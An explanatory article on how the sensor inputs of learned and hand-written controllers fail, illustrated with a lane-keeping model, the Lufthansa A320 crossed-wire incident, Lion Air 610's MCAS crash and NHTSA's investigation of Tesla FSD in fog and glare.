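# How the inputs of learned controllers fail in safety-critical systems

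## What an observation channel is and how it can fail

A learned controller is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose output decides or directly drives the actions of a physical system. Such controllers steer cars, dose insulin and keep drones apart. These uses are safety-critical, meaning that a wrong action can injure or kill someone. The controller's only information about the road, the patient or the airspace is the numbers it receives from sensors and software. If those numbers are wrong, it can run exactly as designed and still cause an accident.

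The vocabulary comes from control engineering and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model learns by trial and error. The *state*, s_t, is the actual condition of the physical system at time t. The *observation*, o_t, is the information the controller receives about that state. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and a learned controller is a policy produced by training. State and observation differ even when nothing is broken. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that receives only its current camera image. Two identical images can correspond to different speeds, so the same action can have different results. Designers work around this by also giving the controller recent images or a speed estimate.

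Each action changes the state, and the changed state produces the next observation. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Control differs in this way from a task like labelling photographs, where a wrong label does not affect the next photograph.

### A car that keeps its lane

Take a car on a straight road. Its state is a single number y, its distance in metres from the centre of the lane, positive to the left. A camera and some software estimate that distance ten times a second, and after each estimate the controller moves the car sideways by a tenth of the offset it has received:

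y_{t+1} = y_t − 0.1 · o_t

With a correct reading, o_t equals y_t and the offset shrinks by 10% per step. A car that starts 0.4 m off-centre is 0.14 m off after one second and 0.05 m off after two. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 1.9 m, a centred car has 0.8 m between it and the line on each side. This calculation leaves out a real car's heading, speed and steering delay.

Real lane-keeping has the same loop with a much richer observation. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes the policy behind openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system. The policy maps a history of camera images and past actions to the next action, which is a desired turning curvature and a desired acceleration. The network also predicts where the lane lines are, but only for display. The steering path contains no number labelled "offset" that an engineer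 could check.

### From the road to the network's input

The *observation channel* is the whole path from a quantity in the world to the controller's input. In the lane example, it begins when light reflects off a painted line. A camera turns the light into an image, a cable or data bus carries the image to a computer, software crops and rescales it, and the result enters the network as an array of numbers.

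Every stage can fail. At the sensor, glare can wash out the line, a knock can turn the camera by a degree, or somebody can lay a false line on the road. On the link, a wire can break or be plugged into the wrong socket, data packets can get lost or queue, and a person with access can read or replace them. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, points out that delays on real networks vary from moment to moment, and that varying delay can bring lost packets and sensors that update out of step.

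The processing stage can fail even when all the hardware works. Bista notes that software can rescale a reading wrongly, omit a variable, or swap readings after a programmer reorganises the code. These bugs are hard to spot because the network still trains on the faulty input and just seems to learn slowly. Bista's remedy is to give the controller the measured values along with their age and a mask that marks which of them are valid.

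An error at one stage doesn't always affect how the vehicle moves. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traces how each error moves through perception, localisation, planning and control. An error does harm only if it gets through every later module, including the one that merges data from several sensors, where a working sensor can override a faulty one. However, the analysis assumes a vehicle built from separate modules and leaves out end-to-end policies like comma.ai's. Such a policy may also learn to discount a bad input, but it has no separate stages where an engineer can see that happen.

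### The failures as formulas

When the channel is healthy, the controller receives the reading o_t = g(s_t), where s_t is the state and g is everything the channel does to it. Each failure is a departure from this normal reading.

| Failure | What the controller receives | In the lane example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (dropout) | no o_t | the camera delivers no frame |
| Late (observation delay of d steps) | o_t = g(s_{t−d}) | the offset from half a second ago |
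| Corrupted | o_t = g(s_t) + e_t | a crooked camera adds 0.5 m |
| Forged (spoofing) | o_t = a value the attacker chose, via a false signal at the sensor | a false line on the road |
| Intercepted and copied | o_t = g(s_t), but an outsider now has it too | somebody records the camera feed |
| Intercepted and replaced | o_t = a value the interceptor chose, on the way from the sensor | somebody swaps the frames on the cable |

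A network has a fixed number of inputs, so when a reading is missing, software has to put something in its place, often zero. *MDRC* (2026), a defence for traffic-signal controllers, models a damaged or jammed sensor with a mask that multiplies the lost readings by zero. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detecting unfamiliar inputs, does the same, reasoning that a policy has rarely received zeros in those places and that the combined input is therefore very unusual. Whether it is unusual depends on what zero means. In the lane example, zero means "perfectly centred", which is a very ordinary reading, and a controller that receives it will do nothing.

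Alves Neto's formula for a constant delay describes late observations. Even a small delay can make a stable loop unstable, and delays are easy to mismeasure. *Alpha* (2026), a set of fault-injection tests for robot arms directed by a language model, simulates lag by giving the planner an older snapshot of the scene. Its "low", "medium" and "high" settings specified delays of about 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. But the simulator had stored only half a second of history when the planner received its snapshot, so all three settings produced the same half-second lag.

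A forged reading changes what the controller receives without changing the actual state of the world. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), a drone receives an adversarial value with probability R and an accurate observation otherwise. Either way, its score depends on where the aircraft really are.

The table sorts failures by what happens to the reading, which the controller cannot always determine. If a knocked camera and an attacker each introduce the same half-metre error, the network receives the same number. The two failures differ in what happens next, because an attacker can watch the car and choose the next value accordingly, whereas a knocked camera stays as it is.

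### Two faults with numbers

Suppose the camera is crooked and adds a constant 0.5 m, so that o_t = y_t + 0.5. The car starts in the centre, but the controller receives an offset of 0.5 m to the left and moves the car right. The car is 0.33 m right of centre after one second and 0.44 m after two, and it settles at 0.5 m, where the true offset and the error cancel and the reading is zero. Someone who looked only at the recorded readings would conclude that the car had corrected a small deviation and then stayed in the centre. In reality, it has 0.3 m of clearance on the right instead of 0.8 m.

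Suppose instead that the reading freezes. A frozen reading is a late one whose delay grows by one step at every step. The car is 0.2 m left of centre when the software hangs, and the controller receives 0.2 m at every step from then on. It moves the car 2 cm to the right each time, or 0.2 m per second. After one second the car reaches the centre, where it should stop, but it keeps moving and reaches the right-hand line five seconds after the freeze.

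If the reading had frozen at zero, the controller would have made no correction, which is adequate only while nothing disturbs the car. In a crosswind that pushes the car sideways at 0.1 m per second, a working control loop lets it settle 0.1 m off centre, where the correction balances the wind. If the reading is stuck at zero, the same wind carries the car to the line in eight seconds.

The crooked camera causes the larger error when the fault begins but does less damage than the frozen sensor. Its reading still changes as the car moves, so feedback still works but steers the car to the wrong position. A frozen reading breaks the feedback loop, and errors that feedback would have corrected then accumulate without limit. Whether a 0.5 m error is tolerable therefore depends on the margin, while for a frozen sensor it depends on how soon somebody notices the fault.

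### Distribution shift

*Distribution shift* occurs when the observations a model receives in use are distributed differently from those in its training data, so that P_use(o) differs from P_train(o). It can occur even when every component works correctly. For example, a clean, well-aligned camera produces an accurate image of a road under fresh snow, but the network may have been trained on no images of snow. Bista describes a gradual shift, in which traffic, users and radio conditions change over the years until valid observations no longer resemble those in the training set.

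A reading can thus be true but unfamiliar, like the snow, or false but familiar, like the 0.5 m from the crooked camera. A check for unfamiliar inputs flags the snow but misses the camera error. Some faults fall in between, with values that are plausible individually but impossible in combination. *OOD-RL-Bench* includes such a fault in one of its tests, which shuffles the values of selected readings over time to mimic crosstalk between sensors or a software mix-up. Similarly, the frozen lane reading of 0.2 m is a normal offset, but it would not normally stay at 0.2 m through ten corrections in a row.

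### Why a learned controller adds a problem of its own

The rule "move by a tenth of the offset" has a known output for every input. If a faulty sensor reports an offset of 40 m, the rule gives an absurd sideways jump of 4 m, but an engineer can foresee this on paper and cap the output. An engineer can't read a trained network's outputs off in the same way. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the examples, and does little to constrain them where there are no examples.

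*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains the mechanism for ReLU networks, a common type that computes a function made of many flat or straight pieces. Training data determine where the pieces go, and beyond the last data point the network extends its outermost piece indefinitely. In one demonstration, the paper fits small networks to the curve x² between −3 and 3. More data improve the fit inside that range by positioning the pieces better. Outside it, a straight line that continues from x = 3 at the curve's slope there reaches 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100. The network performs the same operation outside the range as inside it, so the output alone may not show that the answer is unreliable.

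Some evidence suggests that failures can be milder. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without any input. *Exactness at Inference* treats this as a separate regime, for networks with bounded internal representations. The drift is useful in a classifier because its stated confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs, which gives a warning, but it helps a controller only if the constant output happens to be a safe action.

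In the lane example, suppose the human drivers in the training data never strayed more than half a metre from the centre, and the network copies the steering rule perfectly within that band. A gust then pushes the car further out while the sensor works perfectly. If the network falls back on its blind guess, which on a straight road is roughly "no correction", it does not steer a car 0.7 m out back towards the centre, and the crosswind from before carries the car to the line in one second. Alternatively, the outermost piece, which rests on the few frames near the edge of the data, might slope the wrong way, so that the correction shrinks from 5 cm per step at 0.5 m to nothing at 0.7 m and then changes sign. At 0.72 m the network then steers outwards, the distance beyond 0.7 m grows by a quarter at every step, and the car is over the line in eight steps, which is less than a second. These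 figures are invented, but no test inside the half-metre band would distinguish either network from the correct rule.

Networks can also fit their training examples by relying on features that nobody intended them to use, which researchers call shortcut learning. Goff and colleagues found an example when they trained a policy in a simulator that redraws recorded road images from a shifted viewpoint. The redrawing leaves visual flaws that grow with the shift, and the policy learned to predict the right action from these flaws. This works in the simulator but not on a road, where the flaws are absent. To counter it, the team added noise that limits the information passed on by the image-processing part of the network to roughly 700 bits. They could do this because they had noticed the shortcut. When a shortcut goes undiscovered, the policy depends on an input feature that engineers haven't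 listed and therefore don't protect.

### How errors build up in the loop

Even without an outside disturbance such as a gust of wind, a learned controller's own small mistakes can take it into states unlike those in its training data. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how this happens in imitation learning, in which a model copies recorded expert behaviour. The model deviates slightly from the expert and reaches a state that the expert rarely or never visited. It is less accurate there, so it deviates more and reaches states even further from the expert's.

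Suppose a controller has probability ε of making a mistake at each of T steps. If each mistake causes only one bad step, the expected total is Tε. If a mistake can spoil all the steps after it, the total grows in proportion to T²ε, which *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives as the worst case for plain copying. At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, isolated mistakes would cause an average of 0.06 bad steps a minute, and unrecoverable ones about 18. For continuous actions such as steering, the proof in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) relies on a loop that multiplies some deviation by more than one at each step, as in the example of the wrongly sloped network above.

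*Feedback in Imitation Learning* also notes that plain copying often works in practice, despite the worst case, and that it should work when the model can represent the expert's rule exactly. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a small policy trained on about 3.3 hours of recorded driving drove for hours in the CARLA simulator without a collision. It sometimes recovered from large deviations, although its training data contained no examples of recovery. However, there was no other traffic, and the paper leaves a systematic test over fixed routes to future work.

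Comma.ai's results are harder to dismiss because they come from the developers of a driving system used on public roads and isolate the effect of the training method. Goff and colleagues compared a policy that had learned only from recordings with two that had also driven in simulation and learned from the consequences. The recordings-only policy had the lowest average trajectory error on recorded data, at 0.361 against 0.369 and 0.394. They then started each policy slightly out of position in its lane in 24 simulated scenarios. The recordings-only policy returned to its proper position in 5 of them, while the other two did so in all 24.

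The standard remedy for this gap is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Developers let the policy drive, ask an expert for the right action in each state it reached, add those answers to the training data and train again, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this to openpilot, using a program with access to the map as the expert. On 433 reconstructed street scenes, the policy trained only on human recordings left the road or its route in 56. After training on the expert's corrections, it did so in 16. The researchers chose their method on those same scenes, so the results may overstate the gain. At-fault front collisions stayed at 15. The expert had corrected only the steering and had never demonstrated braking.

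## A crossed wire and a biased sensor in two airliners

Hand-written controllers depend on their inputs as much as learned ones do. In two airliners, the controllers received wrong inputs, one because of a wiring fault and the other because a sensor gave a wrong reading. Both aircraft used hand-written *control laws*, the rules that turn inputs into movements of the wing and tail surfaces, so investigators could trace each error from the input to the flight path.

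### Frankfurt, March 2001

On 20 March 2001 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 took off from Frankfurt for Paris. An A320 pilot steers with a sidestick, a small handle whose position travels as an electrical signal to computers that move the control surfaces. Maintenance work had left wires crossed in the captain's roll signal, so a push to the right arrived as a push to the left.

The journalist Tim van Beveren, writing that year before the official report came out, described what followed. The aircraft hit turbulence just after its nose lifted, and the left wing dipped. The captain moved his stick slightly to the right, but the aircraft banked further left. He pushed harder, and the bank reached 21°. The copilot, whose stick worked correctly, switched priority to his own stick and levelled the aircraft. Unnamed sources close to the investigation told van Beveren that the wingtip came within 0.5 m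 of the ground.

A reversed sign makes a correction push in the wrong direction. In the lane-keeping example, the rule becomes y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1 · y_t, and a car that starts 0.1 m off-centre crosses the line 0.8 m from the centre after 22 steps, or 2.2 seconds. A stronger correction would make the car cross the line sooner.

### Jakarta, October 2018

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737-8 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the left angle-of-attack sensor had a bias of 21°. The sensor is a vane on the side of the nose that turns with the airflow to measure the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, which means it loses lift.

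The left vane's reading went to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function new to the MAX. When a pilot flew by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It used only the vane on the same side as the flight-control computer in use for that flight. Pilots could stop it with their trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. On a 737, pulling back on the control column normally blocks nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that block whenever MCAS was active.

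The stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, started as the nose lifted and ran for most of the flight. After the flaps came up for the last time, MCAS trimmed the nose down at least 26 times in six and a half minutes, and the crew trimmed it back up at least 34 times. The captain usually restored the trim to above 5 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down, before he handed over to the first officer. One eight-second MCAS command took the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units, and the first officer's inputs were too short to undo it. By the time the recording stopped, one minute after he took control, he was pulling with up to 103 pounds of force and the aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet a minute.

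In the lane example, a constant error made the car settle half a metre off-centre. The sensor feeding MCAS read 21° too high, so its reading could return to normal only if the true angle of attack was 21° below normal. In one steep descent, the left vane read 18° and the right one −3°. An aircraft can't hold its height with its angle of attack 21° too low, so the loop had no safe state to settle in.

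The crew of the previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, had dealt with the same fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor, trimmed by hand most of the way and landed safely.

### Where the defects sat and which tests could find them

At Frankfurt the stick and the computer both worked, but the wiring between them was crossed. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensor's internal parts were misaligned. Both defects were constant and independent of the weather. The crossed wires multiplied the roll command by −1, which had no effect while the captain's stick was centred, whereas the vane always added 21° to its reading. The harm from the vane's bias still depended on the situation, because MCAS ran only with the flaps up. KNKT expected no false MCAS activation if the bias was on the right-hand vane and the left computer was in charge.

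A *continuity test* sends a small current through a wire to check whether it is broken. Crossed wires pass if the mechanic checks only that each one conducts. To find the error, the mechanic has to trace every wire from pin to pin against the correct drawing, or move the stick and check that the roll surfaces move in the right direction, not just that they move. Continuity tests could not detect the biased vane's error because its wires conducted properly. Detecting it required comparing the vane's reading with a known angle.

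Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, overhauled the vane in 2017 using a gauge with a "relative" mode, which measures angles from an arbitrary starting point instead of true zero. Investigators later calibrated a similar sensor with the gauge in that mode and produced a 25° error over its whole range. That sensor still passed the workshop's final tests because the gauge applied the same false zero again. KNKT considers this a possible but unproven origin of the 21° error.

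The installation test should have revealed the 21° bias. In November 2018 Boeing and the US National Transportation Safety Board fitted a vane with a deliberate bias of about 33° and followed the maintenance manual's alternative procedure, in which the angle is read with the vane centred and at each end stop. The centre reading was −31.9°, where the manual allows 5° either side of zero. The upper stop gave 67.6° instead of 100°, and the lower stop produced an "invalid" message, presumably because the biased value was outside the permitted range. KNKT concluded that the procedure could also identify a 21° bias. The engineer who installed the vane in Denpasar said the test was satisfactory, but he had not recorded the values, and his photographs of the test computer had not been taken on the accident aircraft.

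### The standard checks on a reading

Engineers can screen a reading before the controller uses it. A *range check* rejects values outside fixed limits, o_min ≤ o_t ≤ o_max, and often catches a broken or shorted wire because these faults can drive a signal to an extreme. A *rate check* rejects a change |o_t − o_{t−1}| larger than the physical system could produce in one step. It catches spikes and sudden jumps but misses slow drift. A *stuck-value check* raises an alarm when a reading stays the same for too many steps. It catches a frozen sensor, but the limit has to allow for quantities that do stay constant.

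Both airliner defects pass the range, rate and freeze checks. Full left roll is a permitted command, and 18° is an ordinary position for a vane that turns 100° each way. The signals also moved at plausible speeds and didn't freeze. Each check examines one channel by itself, where a steady bias or a reversed sign looks normal.

*Comparison* checks one channel against a second and raises an alarm when their readings differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time. Boeing's design for the MAX included an alert for vane readings that differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds in flight. Looser limits cause fewer false alarms but miss more faults, and a 9° bias would never trigger this alert. A 21° bias should have triggered it, but the delivered software enabled the alert only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought that option, and Lion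 Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020.

When two readings disagree, a computer can't tell from them alone which one is wrong. With three channels, it can use *two-out-of-three voting*, in which it accepts a value that at least two channels agree on within a tolerance and ignores the third. A common version takes the middle value. If three vanes read 5°, 5.5° and 26°, the middle value is 5.5°, while the average would be 12.2°.

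The MAX had only two vanes. In its October 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said MCAS would operate only if both agreed, would activate only once in response to an erroneous angle, and would be limited so that pilots could override it with the column. Switching MCAS off when the vanes disagree is reasonable because the aircraft can fly without it, as it had on the previous flight. Two channels would not be enough to keep a function running through a fault if the aircraft could not fly without that function.

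The aircraft had three airspeed indications. Under the checklist, the pilots had to compare them by hand and distrust any that differed by more than 20 knots from a table of expected speeds. The left and right indications differed by only about 15 knots, and the repeated MCAS commands prevented the steady flight that the comparison required.

Comparison and voting also work only if the channels fail separately. Each vane contains two resolvers, which convert its rotation into electrical signals. One supplied MCAS and the other supplied the stall warning. In the workshop demonstration, both resolvers acquired the same false zero, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event causes several supposedly independent channels to fail. Similarly, a computer that compares two copies of a sidestick signal finds no disagreement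 if the polarity of both is reversed.

A source outside the aircraft isn't necessarily independent either. Early in the flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller read him a number from the radar display, but that number came from the aircraft's own transponder.

### When symptoms point to the wrong cause

The faulty vane was a replacement for a sensor with a wiring fault. The captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing since 26 October, showing amber warning flags in place of the numbers. After the crash, examiners found an intermittent break in the coil wiring of one resolver in the old sensor, which made the resolver fail only when cold. In the flight data, the readings dropped out during cruise on two flights, when the measured air temperature reached about −20°C. They remained valid on two short, low flights to Lombok and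 back, then failed again.

A wiring fault can thus come and go with the outside temperature and cause a dropout that looks like a software or sensor problem. Engineers reset the circuit breakers and ran self-tests on the ground, which passed. In Manado they skipped the wiring check because it was raining and there was a risk of lightning. The fault was easier to handle in one respect, because the monitoring circuits recognised the signal as invalid and the displays removed the affected values. The replacement sensor sent a biased signal that looked valid, so the warning flags disappeared and the aircraft became more dangerous.

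The biased vane also misled maintenance staff. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack when calculating airspeed and altitude, so the error spread to both. The crew that landed in Jakarta reported disagreements in airspeed and altitude and a warning light for the control-column feel system, but not the stick shaker or the stabiliser cut-out. An engineer flushed the pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft. The manual's procedures for those two disagreements called for a visual inspection of the vanes but no test of their values. The procedure for an angle-of-attack disagreement included that test, but the alert that would have led the engineer to it was missing.

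The table's rows overlap because "wiring fault" is a cause, while "missing" and "corrupted" describe what the controller receives. The crossed wires at Frankfurt fit the earlier formula for a corrupted reading, with an error e_t of −2 · g(s_t), and a loose connector can produce missing readings. An engineer who has identified the symptom may therefore still need a physical inspection to find the cause.

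| Problem | Where it arises | Would a ground test find it? | In range? | What exposes it in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring fault | a connection | yes, with a pin-to-pin or direction test, unless it is intermittent | often no for a break, yes for crossed wires | an invalid signal, or a response in the wrong direction |
| Missing input | any stage | only if the fault is present at the time | no value, or a substitute | a timeout or validity flag |
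| Late input | link or software | only under realistic load | usually | time stamps |
| Corrupted input | any stage, often the sensor | if constant, yes, against a correct reference | often | comparison with an independent sensor |
| Forged input | an attacker's signal | no, the equipment may be sound | if the attacker chooses | a channel the attacker does not control |
| Unfamiliar input | a gap in the training data | no, there may be no defect | often | comparison with the training data |

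### A learned control law in place of MCAS

An engineer can use MCAS's written threshold, reset time and trim commands to work out how it responds to a 21° error. If Boeing had trained a neural network to do the same job, engineers would have to feed it that error in many flight conditions and record what it did.

The number of conditions to test grows quickly with the number of inputs. Besides the flap position and whether the aircraft is on the ground, MCAS uses angle of attack, pitch rate, true airspeed and Mach number. Twenty values of each of those four quantities make 160,000 combinations, for one size of error at one instant. The test would then have to follow the control loop over time, because each action changes the next reading. With a camera image, which has thousands of inputs or more, engineers can't test every combination.

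MCAS followed a hand-written control law, so its dangerous response could be predicted by working through the law with the right fault in mind. That didn't ensure that anyone would do so or prevent the response. KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate. The reset logic assumed that pilots would trim the aircraft fully back to neutral after each activation, and neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned the system.

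Giving the network both vanes as inputs might not solve the problem. Suppose it estimates the angle of attack as w · L + (1 − w) · R, where L and R are the left and right readings and training sets the weight w. If the vanes always agree in the training data, every value of w fits equally well. When the left vane later reads 21° too high, the estimate is wrong by 21w degrees. The error is zero if the network uses only the right vane (w = 0), 10.5° if it averages the two (w = 0.5) and 21° if it uses only the left (w = 1). Comparing the two readings would reveal the fault, but nothing in the training data would have trained the network to do so.

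Developers can add faulty readings to the training data, although this only covers the faults they include. They can also write code that compares the sensor readings before they reach the network and limits the network's output, much as the revised MCAS compares its two vanes and limits its commands. Neither safeguard requires understanding the network's weights. Comparing two vane angles takes one subtraction, but two cameras in different positions produce different images even when both work, so engineers first have to extract a quantity that should match across the cameras.

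## Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare, dust and fog

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes, while a human driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. FSD senses the road only with cameras, so if low sun, fog or dust degrades the image, the car has no other kind of sensor to check it against. Safety then depends on software that detects whether the cameras are still usable, and on a driver who responds to its warning.

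The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's camera-only driving system since October 2024. The main public account is NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which is the title of both the two-page summary that closed the first phase of the investigation and the summary that opened the second.

### What NHTSA alleges

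NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. A 2021 Model Y had struck and killed a pedestrian, and three Model 3 cars had crashed, all with FSD engaged, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, reports in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* that NHTSA typically completes this stage within 18 months, then closes the case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD, whether or not they have had a problem. The first phase covered 2,410,002 and did not include the 2025 and 2026 model years.

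NHTSA alleges a defect in the *degradation detection system*, the software that should recognise when the cameras no longer give a usable view. It says the software fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". NHTSA does not treat the impairment itself, which fog will always cause, as the defect. Tesla developed the software in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar, which measures distance and speed from radio echoes. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

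NHTSA counts nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the system missed the degradation or warned too late. NHTSA writes that "in each of these crashes" FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This wording covers only the additional crashes, though Electrek applies it to all the crashes under review.

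The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed the required report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented them, since a somewhat earlier warning can still come too late. NHTSA has concerns about the detector both before and after the update. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

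The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six recent incidents that may be related. In a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, US senators also wrote that a car cannot report a crash that destroys its communication system.

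### Events since March 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests, asking for crash records, test results, the detector's error counts and the reasons for each design change (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began. Senator Markey's office reports that lawmakers had earlier asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's five-second disengagement window. If FSD hands over control six seconds before an impact, the crash falls within NHTSA's window but outside Tesla's.

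According to NHTSA, Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The phrase has no fixed technical meaning here. A camera pixel measures the light that reaches it, up to a maximum, and ordinary image processing can then discard detail in very bright areas. If Tesla's network receives the raw measurements, it could use some of that detail, but it could not recover anything from a pixel that had reached its maximum. Fog is a different problem, because too little light from the hidden object reaches the lens. One of NHTSA's requests was for a technical description of the capability, the test results and a list of the cars and software versions that have it.

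Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight answers, including those on photon counting and on each crash, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October Digital Trends reported in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* that the analysis was still under way.

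Little of Tesla's evidence is public. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that the investigation's web page had 55 documents, nearly all of which were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction. Outsiders therefore rely mostly on NHTSA's summaries, which describe a suspected defect that NHTSA has not yet proved.

### Why a blinded camera is hard to recognise

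Fog weakens the contrast between an object and its background exponentially with distance:

C(d) = C_0 · e^(−βd)

C_0 is the contrast close up, d is the distance and β measures how thick the fog is. A common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so a visibility of 100 m means β is about 0.03 per metre. Take a dark car whose brightness differs from its background by 30% of the camera's range. At 50 m the difference is 6.7% of the range, and at 150 m it is 0.33%, less than one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. The camera then produces practically the same image with or without the car, so no software can tell from that image whether the car is there.

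Software can still try to recognise the fog. It might check how far ahead the lane lines remain visible, for instance, but it must know that the lines continue. A smooth pale area can be fog, an overcast sky or the side of a white lorry. Glare is often patchy, and can wash out the vehicle ahead while the nearby lane lines stay sharp and most of the picture looks clear.

Images of fog also pass the range, rate and stuck-value checks. A monitor that flags unfamiliar images can miss fog too, if the training data contain plenty of it. The first clear sign of poor visibility may sometimes be a vehicle that the system detects much closer than it would in clear air. The driver would then get the kind of last-moment warning that NHTSA describes.

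Tesla's detector also appears to be a trained network, or to contain one. NHTSA asks about two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and requests the size of their training sets, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the threshold at which each version triggers. A trained detector can itself become less reliable when conditions differ from those in its training data.

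The choice of threshold trades false alarms against missed or late detections, as with the vane alert on the Boeing 737 MAX. A detector that checks the image once a second and wrongly reports a clear view as degraded once in a thousand times would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one made the car brake, the false alarms would themselves be a hazard. NHTSA asks Tesla which updates since April 2023 reduced false detections and needless braking, and whether those updates increased missed cases.

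### Why a late warning defeats the driver

A warning is useful only if the driver has enough road left to act on it. In this example, a car travelling at 113 km/h (70 mph), or 31.3 m/s, approaches a stopped vehicle on a dry road. We assume that the car can brake at 7 m/s², and that an attentive driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the warning, while one who has to look up and work out what is happening takes 3 seconds. The first driver covers 47 m before braking and the second covers 94 m. Both then need another 70 m to stop.

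| Distance to the stopped vehicle at the warning | Braking starts after 1.5 s | Braking starts after 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | stops 83 m short | stops 36 m short |
| 150 m | stops 33 m short | hits it at 50 km/h |
| 100 m | hits it at 55 km/h | hits it at 108 km/h |
| 30 m | hits it at 113 km/h | hits it at 113 km/h |

The driver's reaction is only the last part of the delay. NHTSA asks Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. The car travels another 31 m in each second before the alert.

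If the driver can see only 100 m, 113 km/h is unsafe even with a perfect warning. With the same assumptions, the attentive driver could stop within 100 m from about 102 km/h and the slower one from about 79 km/h. The system would therefore have to slow the car as soon as visibility falls, before it detects any obstacle. Tesla says FSD version 15, which it began releasing in late 2026, adapts better to bad weather, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü (*Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*).

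Some drivers may need more than three seconds. Digital Trends explains that people become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well, an effect researchers call automation complacency. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which makes false alerts less annoying but real ones easier to overlook.

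Tesla's public statements may add to the problem, because a driver who believes them has less reason to take over when fog appears. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA quotes both statements and asks whether they match what the system was designed to do and what it does in tests.

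A driver's eyes are a separate observation channel from the car's cameras, but the two are not fully independent. Fog affects both, which makes it a common-cause failure. The driver may handle glare better than the cameras do, thanks to a sun visor or a different viewing angle. Electrek describes condensation forming inside a camera's housing, which obscures the camera's view while the driver still sees the road clearly and has no outward sign of the problem.

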